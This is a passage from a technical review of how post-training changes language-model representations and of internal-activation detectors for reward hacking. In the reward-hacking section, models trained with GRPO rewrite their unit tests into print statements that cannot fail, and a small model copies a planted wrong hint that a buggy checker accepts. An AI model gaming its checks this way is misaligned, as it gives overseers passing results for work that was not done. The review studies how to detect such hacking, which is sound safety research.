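The last row separates rank from the number of stages as predictors of the future-task score. After the safety stage, Liu and colleagues added a short "refresh" on general instructions. Effective rank and the future-task score both recovered, even though the model had gone through one more stage. But anisotropy and logit entropy also recovered, and the general instructions may have helped with the future task directly.

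Liu and colleagues describe a regression that could in principle separate these predictors. It predicts the future-task score from effective rank, anisotropy, drift from the base model, logit entropy and the overlap between LoRA updates, while allowing for differences between model families and stage sequences. The text and tables, including those in the appendix, do not report its coefficients or confidence intervals. The researchers used three random seeds for the main runs on small models, but the tables do not show how much the results varied between seeds.

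Parts of the paper read more like a plan for a study than a report of one. One table lists the "expected interpretation" of each robustness check, and another lists the "evidence needed" to answer each question. The text describes controls such as shuffled labels and adapters that do nothing, but gives no numerical results for them. It also states that the score on the trained task rises at every stage, although the table of scores shows a small drop after code training.

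Another table in the paper covers four models and four domains. In every model, code had the least collapse and the highest future-task score, followed by mathematics, long reasoning and safety. This consistent ordering is better evidence of a link between collapse and future-task performance than a single sequence. However, the collapse score combines effective rank with several other measures, and the domains differ in ways other than collapse.

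Liu and colleagues' theory suggests a sharper test, which is whether collapse does the most harm to tasks that rely on the directions that lost variance. If a new task depends on one direction, the number of examples needed to learn it grows roughly as $1/\sigma_v^2$, where $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of the hidden states along that direction. Effective rank does not measure the variance along a particular direction, because it summarises all the directions at once and can fall when the variance along one of them grows. Such growth might still slow learning, but by a different mechanism, since very large variance along the leading direction limits how big a training step can safely be.

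### Why the rank values are hard to compare

Liu and colleagues' starting effective rank of 0.74 is high and hard to reconcile with other measurements, although those come from different models. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 dimensions, so 0.74 means about 1,140 directions, which would require a fairly flat spectrum, with a power-law exponent of roughly 0.5. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* reports about 19% for Qwen3-0.6B at the last layer and far less at a middle layer, where oversized states dominated. Liu and colleagues' formula does not correct for such states, and their table gives one value per checkpoint without naming the layer.

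It is also unclear whether the table's anisotropy values were measured before or after centring. After centring, the average is usually close to zero, so 0.19 would be unusually high. The healthy Qwen3-0.6B runs averaged 0.39 before centring, so 0.08 would be low by that measure.

Other measures give much smaller values. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports an intrinsic dimension of about 5 to 38 in models with 768 to 4,096 dimensions. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a possibly curved surface. Points along a spiral have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because distance along the spiral is enough to locate each one, but their effective rank can be near 3 if the spiral extends in three directions. In the Llama models, a lower intrinsic dimension was associated with better performance. Neither an intrinsic dimension of 20 nor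 an effective rank of 1,140 is evidence of collapse by itself.

### How text, layer and model can reverse the result

Li and colleagues took their measurements on general web text, while Liu and colleagues used prompts and responses from domains that included the ones they trained on. *Less is More* (2025) suggests that this difference could matter. It fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on dialogues and found that the intrinsic dimension around individual hidden states fell on the dialogues but hardly changed on Wikipedia or Reddit text. If SFT affects chat models in the same way, researchers who use web text could miss a contraction that is clear on the training data.

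The two groups also chose different tokens. Li and colleagues used one state per text, which captures differences between texts. Liu and colleagues' main analysis used all the sampled tokens, so it also captures differences within each text. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the two kinds of variation separately, and one can rise while the other falls.

A study that measures only last-token states could report an expansion in the same model where a study of all token states reports a collapse. For example, suppose the hidden states vary between texts along two directions, with variances of 4 and 1, and within each text along two others, with variances of 4 each, but the last position has the same value along the latter two in every text. Training then raises the smaller between-text variance from 1 to 4 and cuts both within-text variances to 0.5. The effective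 rank of the last-token states rises from 1.65 to 2, while the effective rank of all token states falls from 3.62 to 2.83.

Li and colleagues checked that their pretraining results held across layers, datasets, sample sizes and text lengths. They did not report the same checks for post-training, where studies disagree on whether effective rank rises or falls. Liu and colleagues found the largest changes in the middle and late layers and report that safety training mainly concentrated the hidden states of tokens late in a response. A measurement from one layer or token position might therefore not represent the others.

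Whether effective rank rises or falls during post-training can also depend on the starting model. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using only the part of the hidden state that it calls the prediction interface. The participation ratio ranged from 2.89 to 7.21 in the base models and from 3.6 to 5.0 in the tuned ones, so it must have risen for the lowest base model and fallen for the highest. A different count of directions in the same study fell in all the pairs but Gemma 27B, so the direction of change also depended on the measure.

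Finally, the models and their training differed. Tülu has 8 billion parameters and went through one broad SFT stage, while Qwen2.5-1.5B went through four narrower ones with LoRA. The simplest way to resolve the disagreement would be to measure the effective rank of both sets of checkpoints on both sets of texts, reporting last tokens and all tokens separately.

### Whether training moves existing structures

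Effective rank does not show which directions a model uses. Hidden states with variances of 7, 1, 1 and 1 along four principal directions have an effective rank of 2.56, whichever direction has the 7. A training stage could therefore completely change the directions in which the hidden states vary most without changing their effective rank.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, tracked the directions associated with two behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B: repetition and sycophancy, which means going along with a user's stated belief or preference. They trained a simple classifier to select feedforward units whose activations distinguished examples of the behaviour from other examples. It selected 26 units for repetition and 92 for sycophancy. They then found the few directions along which these activations varied most, and compared this subspace before and after training:

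$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i$$

Here $k$ is the number of directions and the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the two subspaces. The overlap $S$ is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random 9-dimensional subspaces of a 26-dimensional space have an average overlap of 9/26, or about 0.35.

Juntong Wang and colleagues trained the model to show each behaviour more and, separately, to show it less. The average overlap with the base model was 0.94 after DPO and 0.75 after SFT. When they applied DPO after SFT, the overlap was between 0.60 and 0.72, lower than after SFT alone in all four cases. They conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the structures behind a behaviour, whereas reward optimisation mostly changes how strongly the model uses them.

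However, DPO also changed behaviour much less than SFT did. On the first of two sycophancy scores, the model reached 0.37 after DPO meant to increase sycophancy and 0.34 after DPO meant to reduce it, compared with 0.89 and 0.44 for SFT. A method that barely changes a behaviour could be expected to leave the related structures in place. The old structures also remained useful after SFT, since the base model's subspace still separated examples of each behaviour 81% to 97% as well as the new one did. DPO was the only form of reward optimisation in these controlled runs, so the results do not cover RLVR.

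*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) partly answers the objection about the size of the change. It examined how the effects of giving a model a persona change between training stages. In OLMo-3, these effects changed about as much during DPO as during SFT. But multiplying all the earlier effects by a single number accounted for much more of the change during DPO than during SFT, leaving 27% of the squared error in OLMo-3 and 22% in Tülu. DPO therefore mostly strengthened existing effects, even though the change was large. The final stage changed them very little.

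Reinforcement learning may reorganise a model more gradually than SFT. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) tracked how internal features ranked by importance at successive checkpoints. The ranking changed little after the early checkpoints under SFT but kept changing under reinforcement learning, where some previously prominent features became less important. This is another reason not to assume that RLVR preserves a model's structures as well as DPO did in the Llama experiments.

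### Output entropy as a rival predictor

It may be possible to tell whether a model can still learn without examining its hidden states. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) tested whether the entropy of a model's output after SFT predicts how well later reinforcement learning will work. "Rank" in the title means the order of checkpoints from best to worst, not effective rank. They measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities where the answer begins, which takes one forward pass per prompt.

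Two code models were trained with SFT for 1 to 5.8 passes over the same data, and each checkpoint was then trained with GRPO, using three random seeds. The last column of the table below comes from a separate test with more samples per problem.

| SFT passes | Entropy (nats) | pass@1 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL | Change in pass@10 after RL (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Coder-3B** | | | | |
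| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | −6.7 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | −1.7 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | −6.1 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | −11.0 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | −14.8 |
| **DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B** | | | | |
| 1.0 | 0.399 | 35.1% | 86.1% | +0.3 |
| 1.9 | 0.274 | 38.3% | 89.1% | +2.4 |
| 3.8 | 0.285 | 41.3% | 88.1% | +1.7 |
| 5.8 | 0.185 | 41.3% | 88.8% | +2.1 |

In the Qwen model, the checkpoint that looked best before reinforcement learning did worst during it. Higher entropy correlated with better results (rank correlation +0.69), but pass@1 was at least as good a predictor, with higher scores correlating with worse results (−0.75). In the DeepSeek model, entropy fell by more than half, yet every checkpoint improved slightly. Its entropy after 5.8 passes was lower than that of the best Qwen checkpoint, so low entropy alone did not predict failure.

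The size of the effect in Qwen also depends on the test. The best scores during training differed by 32 points between the first and last checkpoints, but in the separate test after training, pass@10 differed by 4.4 points (59.7% for the first checkpoint and 55.3% for the last).

Aphale and Liu attribute the difference between the models to how GRPO learns. GRPO compares eight answers to the same problem and learns nothing if all eight are right or all eight are wrong. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^8+(1-p)^8$, which is about 19% at a success rate of 18.7% and 85% at a success rate of 2%. The most heavily trained Qwen checkpoint fell to a 2% success rate within 200 steps in one run, while the DeepSeek checkpoints started at 35% or more. This explains why the Qwen model had trouble recovering, but not why its success rate fell, since it began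 with the highest success rate of the five Qwen checkpoints.

Raising the entropy artificially did not help. Aphale and Liu repeated the longest SFT run on Qwen with label smoothing, which trains a model to leave some probability on every token in the vocabulary. Pass@1 rose to 60% before reinforcement learning, but the best pass@10 during reinforcement learning was only 21%, the lowest of any run. This result, from one seed, suggests that entropy is a useful warning sign only when it reflects variety among plausible answers, not probability spread over irrelevant tokens.

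Entropy and effective rank can also change independently. If training doubles the length of the output layer's token vectors, every logit doubles. Two tokens with probabilities of 73% and 27% would move to 88% and 12%, and the entropy would fall from 0.58 to 0.37 nats, but the hidden states and their effective rank would stay the same. Aphale and Liu did not measure effective rank, so their experiment does not show whether it predicts better than entropy. In Liu and colleagues' sequence, the two measures fell and recovered together. But in Tülu, SFT raised effective rank. If it also lowered output entropy, as it did in the two code models, the two measures would have moved in opposite directions.

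## Detecting reward hacking from internal activations

Several signals inside a model separate hacked responses from normal ones, but effective rank is not one of them. These signals include how far a response lies from those the model gave before reinforcement learning, the size of the last layer's output, and how far the hidden states lie along one chosen direction. There is good evidence that hacked responses look different inside the model, but much less that the difference appears before the hacking does, or that a detector built for one task works on another.

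### Distance from normal responses

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses the hidden state for each response into 128 or 256 numbers and scores the response from those alone. Training adds a penalty to the usual Bradley–Terry loss to pull the compressed vectors towards a standard normal distribution. Keeping any detail of a response increases this penalty, so the model should keep only the details that help predict which response people prefer. Researchers call this an information bottleneck.

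Miao, Ding and colleagues used InfoRM to examine responses from four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, before and after RLHF, on prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it repeated itself heavily, refused a harmless request out of caution, or strayed far from the question. In InfoRM's compressed space, the hacked responses lay well outside the region that the SFT model's responses occupied, while most of the RLHF model's other responses stayed inside it.

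To measure this, they used the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

Here $s$ is a response's compressed vector, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the vectors for the SFT model's responses. The formula measures the shift along each principal direction in standard deviations. If the variances are 7, 1, 1 and 1, as in the earlier worked example, a shift of 6 counts as 2.3 along the first direction but 6 along any other. This weighting made a difference for Llama-2-7B on one dataset, where hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily under ordinary distance and cosine distance was close to zero for almost all of them.

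The researchers report the share of responses that are outliers throughout a training run. A response is an outlier if its squared distance exceeds that of 99% of draws from a normal distribution. In 128 dimensions, such draws have an average squared distance of 128, and the cutoff is about 168. The share of outliers stayed low early in training and later rose sharply.

A high share of outliers shows that the responses have changed, but not that they have become worse. If training widened the responses' spread by 15% in every direction, the average squared distance would rise to 169 and about half of the responses would count as outliers, even if all were good. The real false-alarm rate may differ from 1%, because the method first discards unusual SFT responses and applies a mapping that makes hacked responses stand out more.

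The pattern also depends on the compression. In a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. InfoRM can still monitor a language model trained against a different reward model, but the developer has to train InfoRM first.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, compared a language model's hidden states for responses that exploited the reward model and for normal responses. For each of 100 prompts, they sorted responses by hand into eight of each kind. They ran these through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and averaged the last layer's hidden states over all tokens. The average cosine similarity was 0.67 among the exploiting responses, 0.75 among the normal ones, and 0.45 between the two groups.

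The groups clearly differ, but over-optimised responses were less alike than normal ones. If over-optimisation had made the hidden states collapse towards a common direction, we would expect those responses to be more alike.

The averages are not enough to determine how accurate a detector would be. If every state has length 1, the centres of the two groups are about 0.72 apart. A typical over-optimised response lies 0.57 from its group's centre, and a typical normal response lies 0.50 from its own, so whether the groups overlap depends on the directions in which the responses vary.

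Differences in wording might also explain the result. Huang and colleagues describe a case in which a language model exploited a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. Eight responses full of apologies would have different hidden states from eight direct answers even if no reward model had been involved.

### Energy loss in the last layer

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, define the energy of a hidden state as the sum of the absolute values of its entries. (It has no connection with hyperspherical energy.) The energy loss of a layer is the energy that goes in minus the energy that comes out:

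$$\Delta E(x)=\lVert h^{\text{in}}(x)\rVert_1-\lVert h^{\text{out}}(x)\rVert_1$$

A layer that receives (3, −4, 2) and outputs (1, −2, 1) has an energy loss of 9 − 4 = 5. The energy loss of a whole response is the average over its tokens.

One study used PPO to train four models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B) on chat and on summarising forum posts. In all four, energy loss in the last layer rose gradually during training, mostly because the layer's output shrank. Hacked responses had larger energy losses than normal responses from the same model. Earlier layers sometimes followed the same pattern, but less consistently. The evidence is a set of histograms, which show a clear shift but give no error rate.

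For chat, GPT-4 again supplied the labels, and it agreed with two human experts on 97.5% of 200 cases. GPT-4 could not identify hacked summaries precisely, so the researchers used InfoRM to label the summaries. Their result on summaries therefore shows that two internal signals agree. InfoRM agreed with the human experts on 95% of 200 summaries, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share were hacked. If only 5% were hacked, a detector that called every summary normal would also reach 95% agreement.

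The paper also offers a theoretical reason for the pattern, based on the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ between prompt and response, which measures how much the response depends on the prompt:

$$I(X;Y)\le\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E(X)+\alpha)^2\big]+\log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is the average output energy minus the average input energy. When the energy loss is below $-\alpha$, increasing the energy loss lowers the bound. The researchers conclude that a rising energy loss can make responses less relevant to the prompt.

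The bound gives little support for this conclusion. The expectation in the formula is the variance of the energy loss, because $-\alpha$ is defined as the average loss. Adding the same amount to every response's loss would therefore leave the bound unchanged. Hacked responses have unusually high losses, so most of them should lie above the average, where a further rise loosens the bound. Miao, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect above the threshold is an open question. The bound also cannot hold in general. If the energy loss were the same for every prompt and $\sigma$ were 0.1, the right-hand side would be −1.38, but mutual information is never negative.

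Their direct measurement is better evidence. In three models, they compared how predictable a response was with and without the preceding context. Responses with very high energy loss depended less on the context, as one would expect if the model were relying on phrases the reward model scores highly.

### A direction for taking shortcuts

In chat, someone has to judge whether a response is reward hacking. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, avoided this by using a coding task where cheating is easy to identify. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on programming problems and let the models rewrite the function that tests their code, though the prompts never suggested it. A model earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and another 3 if all the tests passed.

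Both models went through the same stages with five random seeds. In about the first 10 steps, they often rewrote the tests, but their own code usually failed the new tests. They then returned to solving the problems, with little success. After about step 25, they began to replace the tests with print statements that could not fail, and soon did so most of the time. When the researchers gave Phi-4-mini easier problems, it kept solving them without cheating. Limiting how many correct answers could contribute to each update made both models return to cheating sooner.

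To look for a matching internal signal, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences about taking shortcuts, none of them about coding. In one pair, the shortcut sentence describes a worker who closes support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures, and the honest sentence describes a worker who fixes the underlying problem. Wu and Tang subtracted the honest sentence's hidden state from the shortcut sentence's, using layers 60% to 75% of the way through the model. Averaging this difference over 60 pairs gave a direction $d$, and a response with hidden state $h$ gets the score $h\cdot d$. They used the same method to build directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated.

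The average shortcut score rose with the rate of cheating and stayed flat in runs where the models could not edit the tests. The score separated hacked responses from others with an AUC of 97.0, meaning that a randomly chosen hacked response outscored a randomly chosen other response 97% of the time (chance is 50%). Directions for wordiness, formality and code style had AUCs of 51 to 57.

The deception scores of hacked and honest responses overlapped considerably. Evaluation awareness rose moderately in Phi-4-mini but hardly changed in Llama. All three directions had correctly classified the 20 held-out sentence pairs, so success on sentences did not predict success on code.

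Wu and Tang suggest that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking, not as deliberate deception. A simpler explanation is that their shortcut sentences describe gaming a metric, which is almost exactly what the models did, while several of the deception sentences describe hidden goals. The labels on the directions are therefore weak evidence about the models' motives.

Changes during training could also inflate the AUC if it pools responses from different steps. Suppose every response scores 1 early in training, when 10% are hacked, and 2 late in training, when 90% are. The score cannot separate hacked from unhacked responses at the same step, yet pooling equal numbers from the two steps gives an AUC of 90. The flat scores in the runs without access to the tests make a general drift unlikely, but AUCs for single steps would show whether pooling inflated the result.

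### How much the text already reveals

The labels in these studies come almost entirely from the output. GPT-4 and the human judges looked for visible faults such as repetition, and rewritten tests can be seen in the code. Measured against these labels, an internal detector can at best match the check that produced them. It would be useful mainly if it were cheaper to run than that check, or if it also caught hacks that aren't visible in the text.

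Few of the studies compare their detector with simpler signals. To justify the Mahalanobis distance, Miao, Ding and colleagues compared it with two other distances, but not with response length or a count of repeated phrases. Length alone would probably miss some hacks, because a length penalty did not fully prevent hacking in the energy-loss experiments and short replies can still be overcautious. Wu and Tang used a language model's judgment of the output as a penalty during training, but did not compare its accuracy with that of the shortcut direction.

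A small 2026 experiment made the comparison directly by training Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on arithmetic, using a checker with a deliberate bug. The checker accepted the correct answer, but also the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. For 25 − 12 − 18, it would accept both −5 and 55.

The model never found this loophole by itself. The experimenter then put the wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, added an example that copied such a hint, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the model's accuracy fell from 64% to zero, and it copied the hint every time.

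The experimenter then trained linear probes on the model's activations to tell hacked from honest responses. Responses to the same prompt never appeared in both the training and the test data.

| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probe, average over the response | 99.8 |
| Probe, first few tokens of the response | 99.6 |
| Probe, last token of the prompt | 56.5 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 54 |
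| Whether the answer matches the hint | 100 |
| Size of the answer | 98 |
| Model's own output probability | 91 |

The probes detected reward hacking almost perfectly, but comparing the answer with the hint detected it perfectly and needed no access to the model. The size of the answer alone worked nearly as well as a probe, because treating minus signs as plus signs makes the result larger.

A probe would be more useful if the model hid the copied answer behind plausible working. To encourage this, the experimenter changed the checker to require at least four lines of calculation, but not to check whether they were right. The model worked out the answers instead of learning to fake the working, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. GRPO can only reinforce what a model already does sometimes, and this model apparently never produced a disguised hack.

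The result is a good reason not to use probes where a simple and complete check exists. However, it comes from single runs of one very small model, and arithmetic answers are unusually easy to check. A program can pass every available test and still be wrong. Larger models can also find loopholes without a hint, as some did in Helff and colleagues' train puzzles. Internal signals can add more information in such cases, but testing them requires labels from another source.

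### Whether the signal comes before the hacking

The table below shows how far each study tested its signal.

| Signal | Distinguishes hacked responses | Appears before hacking | Works on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM outliers | Yes, in four models | No lead time measured | New prompts, similar kinds of hacking |
| Energy loss | Yes, in four models | No lead time measured | Chat and summaries, with separate training |
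| Hidden-state similarity | Yes, in one model | Not tested | Not tested |
| Shortcut direction | Yes, in two models | No lead time measured | From general sentences to one coding task |
| Linear probe | Yes, in one model | Near chance before the response | Not tested |

An early warning from a detector could mean either that a model is about to reward hack on a particular prompt or, during training, that hacking will soon become common.

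Only the arithmetic experiment tested the first kind of warning, and its probe did little better than chance at the last token of the prompt. The score of 99.6 for the first few tokens of the response is not a prediction, because the hacked responses were a few tokens long and those tokens already contained the answer.

A shortcut score computed from the prompt alone cannot predict individual hacks either. Wu and Tang describe their training penalty as using the hidden state at the prompt's last token. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so they all share that state and would get the same score. A score that distinguishes between them has to be computed from the response, after the model has begun writing it.

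The second kind of warning requires evidence that the signal rises before hacking does. The average shortcut score closely followed the rate of cheating, but that does not show that the score rose first. An early warning would also have been hard to define in these runs, because the models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, though they failed.

Energy loss rose gradually throughout PPO training, while the quality of the answers improved at first and fell only later. A developer therefore could not tell from the rise alone when hacking was about to begin. That would require choosing a threshold on some runs and testing it on others.

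InfoRM has the best indirect evidence that the outlier share rises soon enough to be useful. With Llama-2-7B, stopping training based on this share gave better answers than either training against a standard reward model to the end or using a KL penalty. But stopping early for any reason might have helped, so the fair comparison is with a run that stops when a judge finds that its answers are getting worse. The common-mode offset described earlier sometimes gave a longer warning, but it warned of endless repetition after preference training rather than reward hacking.

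### Whether detectors work on new tasks

InfoRM's 15 datasets cover many subjects, including factual questions, common sense and safety. The main reward model was trained only on comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, so most of these prompts were new to it. But GPT-4 checked for the same three faults in every dataset, so the kinds of hack stayed the same. The results show that the detector works on different prompts, but not that it would catch an unfamiliar kind of hack.

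The shortcut direction came from sentences about matters such as support tickets and surveys, yet it detected rewritten tests in code. It also remained valid after training. When Wu and Tang rebuilt the direction from the trained models, its cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.99, whether or not the models had learned to cheat.

Hidden states are not usually that stable. When Huang and colleagues ran the same response through one model at steps 60, 120, 180 and 240 of its training, the response's average hidden state differed noticeably between checkpoints. A detector based on similarity to old examples might therefore need recalibrating during training.

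None of these studies tested the shortcut direction on repetitive chat answers or InfoRM on rewritten unit tests. The two kinds of hacking look very different, so a detector for one could easily miss the other.

Detection is also harder when hacking is rare. By the end of Wu and Tang's training, Phi-4-mini cheated on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%. Suppose instead that 1% of responses are hacked, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Only about 15% of the flagged responses would then be hacked. For everyday monitoring, the false-alarm rate on honest responses matters more than the AUC.

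### Why these signals are not rank

None of these studies reports effective rank, and their signals can change while effective rank stays the same or rises. In the earlier example with variances of 7, 1, 1 and 1, the effective rank is 2.56. If a tenth of the responses moved 6 units along the last direction, the Mahalanobis distance would flag most of them. The variance along that direction would grow from 1 to 4.24, and the effective rank would rise to 2.98, which someone looking for a collapse would interpret as richer representations.

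Energy loss depends on the size of the hidden states, but effective rank does not. Halving all eight hidden states in the same example would raise the energy loss by about 1.4 on average and leave the effective rank at 2.56. If the states are measured before the model's final normalisation step, halving them would not change the text either, because that step rescales each state.

The shortcut score measures position along one direction. Centring removes any shift that all the responses share, just as it removes the common-mode offset, but a shift in only some responses could raise or lower the effective rank.

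The arithmetic experiment included a measurement related to rank, taken before the experimenter planted the bug. After honest training, the model's accuracy had risen from 69% to 84%. The experimenter compared its hidden states with the original model's on the same correct answers. In the early to middle layers, a single direction accounted for 40% to 50% of the change. This shows that a change concentrated in few directions can come from learning the task properly, although it measures the rank of the change rather than the rank of the hidden states.

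Rank might still detect some hacks, such as repetitive responses, though counting repeated phrases would take less computation. Tang and Yang's stable rank often predicted which of two ordinary responses people preferred, but its accuracy on responses from models that have learned to exploit a reward is unknown.

Wu and Tang's coding runs would be good for testing effective rank because they have reliable labels at every step, several random seeds, and matching runs in which the models could not edit the tests. A researcher could measure effective rank at each checkpoint on one fixed set of programs, some honest and some with rewritten tests. If it fell equally in both kinds of run, the fall would reflect the amount of training. If it fell only where the models learned to cheat, and did so before step 25, that would be the first evidence that a loss of rank can predict this kind of hacking.

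## Experiments that change representations or updates on purpose

If losing rank makes a model generalise badly or exploit its reward, preserving rank should help. Several groups have tested related ideas by deliberately changing a model's representations or weight updates. Most of their methods helped, but few of the experiments show whether the trained model's hidden states kept more of their rank. Some methods may work simply because the model changes less.

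Aghajanyan and colleagues (2020) argued in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* that ordinary fine-tuning degrades the representations a model learned in pretraining and makes it generalise worse. They proposed two methods, R3F and R4F. R3F penalises the model when a small change to its input changes its predictions. R4F also limits how much the final classification layer's output can change when its input changes. The methods beat standard fine-tuning on sentence classification, summarisation and transfer to other languages.

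The R3F paper uses "collapse" to mean that representations become less useful, which need not involve a fall in effective rank. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) also defines it as a loss of expressive power, whether or not the model gets worse at its pretraining task. R3F's success is only weak evidence for a geometric explanation, because smoother predictions could improve generalisation without affecting rank.

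### Rewarding text with a high stable rank

Tang and Yang's method, SR-GRPO, uses stable rank as the reward in GRPO, so it needs no human labels or correct answers. The model writes eight responses to each prompt. A frozen copy of the original model then processes each response, and the stable rank of the copy's last-layer hidden states is that response's reward.

The table compares SR-GRPO with training on two other rewards: the score from a trained reward model, and how predictable the response is (low perplexity). The first column gives the average score on two tests of science and general knowledge, and the second gives the average on four mathematics tests.

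| Training | Science and knowledge (%) | Mathematics (%) | Chat (Elo rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct** | | | |
| None | 33.3 | 28.0 | 1036.2 |
| Reward model | 31.4 | 27.3 | 1043.3 |
| Perplexity | 33.1 | 29.1 | 1040.9 |
| SR-GRPO | 34.5 | 32.4 | 1062.4 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B** | | | |
| None | 35.8 | 58.5 | 913.5 |
| Reward model | 35.3 | 62.7 | 918.4 |
| Perplexity | 35.3 | 63.8 | 917.0 |
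| SR-GRPO | 38.4 | 64.7 | 932.5 |

SR-GRPO did best in every column, but some of the gains are fragile. More than half of the Qwen model's improvement in math comes from a 30-problem competition, where it went from one correct answer to four. Most of the DeepSeek model's improvement comes from OlympiadBench, where its score rose from 43.6% to 58.5%. Every other reward that Tang and Yang tried also raised that score to at least 55%, so most of the gain did not depend on stable rank.

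Tang and Yang tested whether stable rank identifies good text, not whether preventing collapse improves a model. The score depends on how the frozen copy represents the text, and they did not measure the trained model's own stable rank before and after training. Stable rank can identify good text without any training. When the original Qwen model wrote 16 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest stable rank, its average over five benchmarks rose from 35.0% to 41.0%, compared with 36.3% for a random choice among the 16. The SR-GRPO model averaged 37.0% with one answer per question.

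Freezing the copy prevents the model from raising its score by changing its hidden states while writing the same text, which is one kind of reward hacking, but the model can still raise its score by changing the text. Suppose a response has 100 tokens whose hidden states all have the same length and a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.4. Its uncentred stable rank is 100/(1 + 99 × 0.4), or about 2.5. If the similarity drops to 0.2, the stable rank rises to about 4.8. A model might do this by jumping between unrelated words.

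Tang and Yang found the opposite pattern in ordinary responses, where a high stable rank went with smoother transitions between sentences and less repetition. It also went with fewer sentences (correlation −0.37), so a model could perhaps gain reward by leaving out useful detail. These correlations are moderate, and they might not hold for text that a model has optimised to score well. The KL penalty discourages such text, and the benchmark gains suggest that exploitation was not a serious problem within the 300 to 400 training steps. Much longer training with a weaker penalty would be a harder test.

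### Effective rank as a guide to exploration

Another method, VERL, adds a bonus based on effective rank to RLVR. Huang, Huang and colleagues first described it in 2025 in *Beyond the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, then published it in 2026 as *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*. They treat the effective rank of a response's hidden states as a measure of exploration, and how fast that rank grows as a measure of exploitation, meaning how quickly the model develops its current line of reasoning.

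If the effective rank is 10, 16 and 20 at three successive points in a response, its velocity is 6 and then 4, and its acceleration is −2. VERL also smooths these figures. The bonus rewards rank and velocity, and the acceleration determines how much weight each gets. Fanding Huang and colleagues found almost no correlation between rank and velocity, which suggests that training can increase both.

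VERL improved both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics for Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The largest gain was 21.4 percentage points, on questions from China's 2024 university entrance exam. However, a high effective rank or velocity sometimes accompanied wrong answers, and acceleration distinguished right from wrong answers more reliably.

The main comparison, between training with and without the bonus, does not isolate the effect of rank, because any bonus that differs between responses changes which ones the model learns from. A useful control would keep the sizes of the bonuses but assign them to responses at random, or base them on response length.

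In the VERL measurements, the effective rank across the whole dataset rose during GRPO as validation scores improved. Li and colleagues found that it fell during RLVR in Tülu. The findings may be compatible because they used fixed web text, whereas the VERL measurements used the model's own answers, which may have become more varied.

*ReLaX* also uses hidden states to encourage exploration in RLVR. It measures how these states change from one token to the next, using a linear approximation of the changes, and does not measure their effective rank.

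### Low-rank updates and low-rank hidden states

Some experiments restrict the rank of the weight update instead. In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the gradients from a group of sampled answers had an effective rank of about 2, whether the group contained two, four or eight answers, although the maximum with eight was 7. The model still learned faster with larger groups, because they gave a better estimate of the update directions.

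A low-rank update can raise or lower the effective rank of the hidden states. Suppose a layer passes on four inputs unchanged, with variances of 7, 1, 1 and 1. An update that changes only the weight on the first input has a rank of 1. If it doubles that weight, the first variance becomes 28 and the effective rank of the outputs falls from 2.56 to 1.53. If it cuts the weight by 62%, all four variances are about 1 and the effective rank rises to about 4.

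### Keeping only the leading part of an update

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, started from earlier evidence that the leading singular component of an RLVR update carries most of the gain in reasoning. They tested what happens when training keeps only this component. Every 10 steps, they replaced the total weight change $\Delta W$ with

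$$\Delta\hat W=\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F}{\lVert\Delta W^{(1)}\rVert_F}\,\Delta W^{(1)}$$

where $\Delta W^{(1)}$ is the leading component and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They added the result to the original weights and continued training from there. The fraction stretches the leading component to the size of the full update. If the component holds 4% of the squared size, for example, the fraction is 5.

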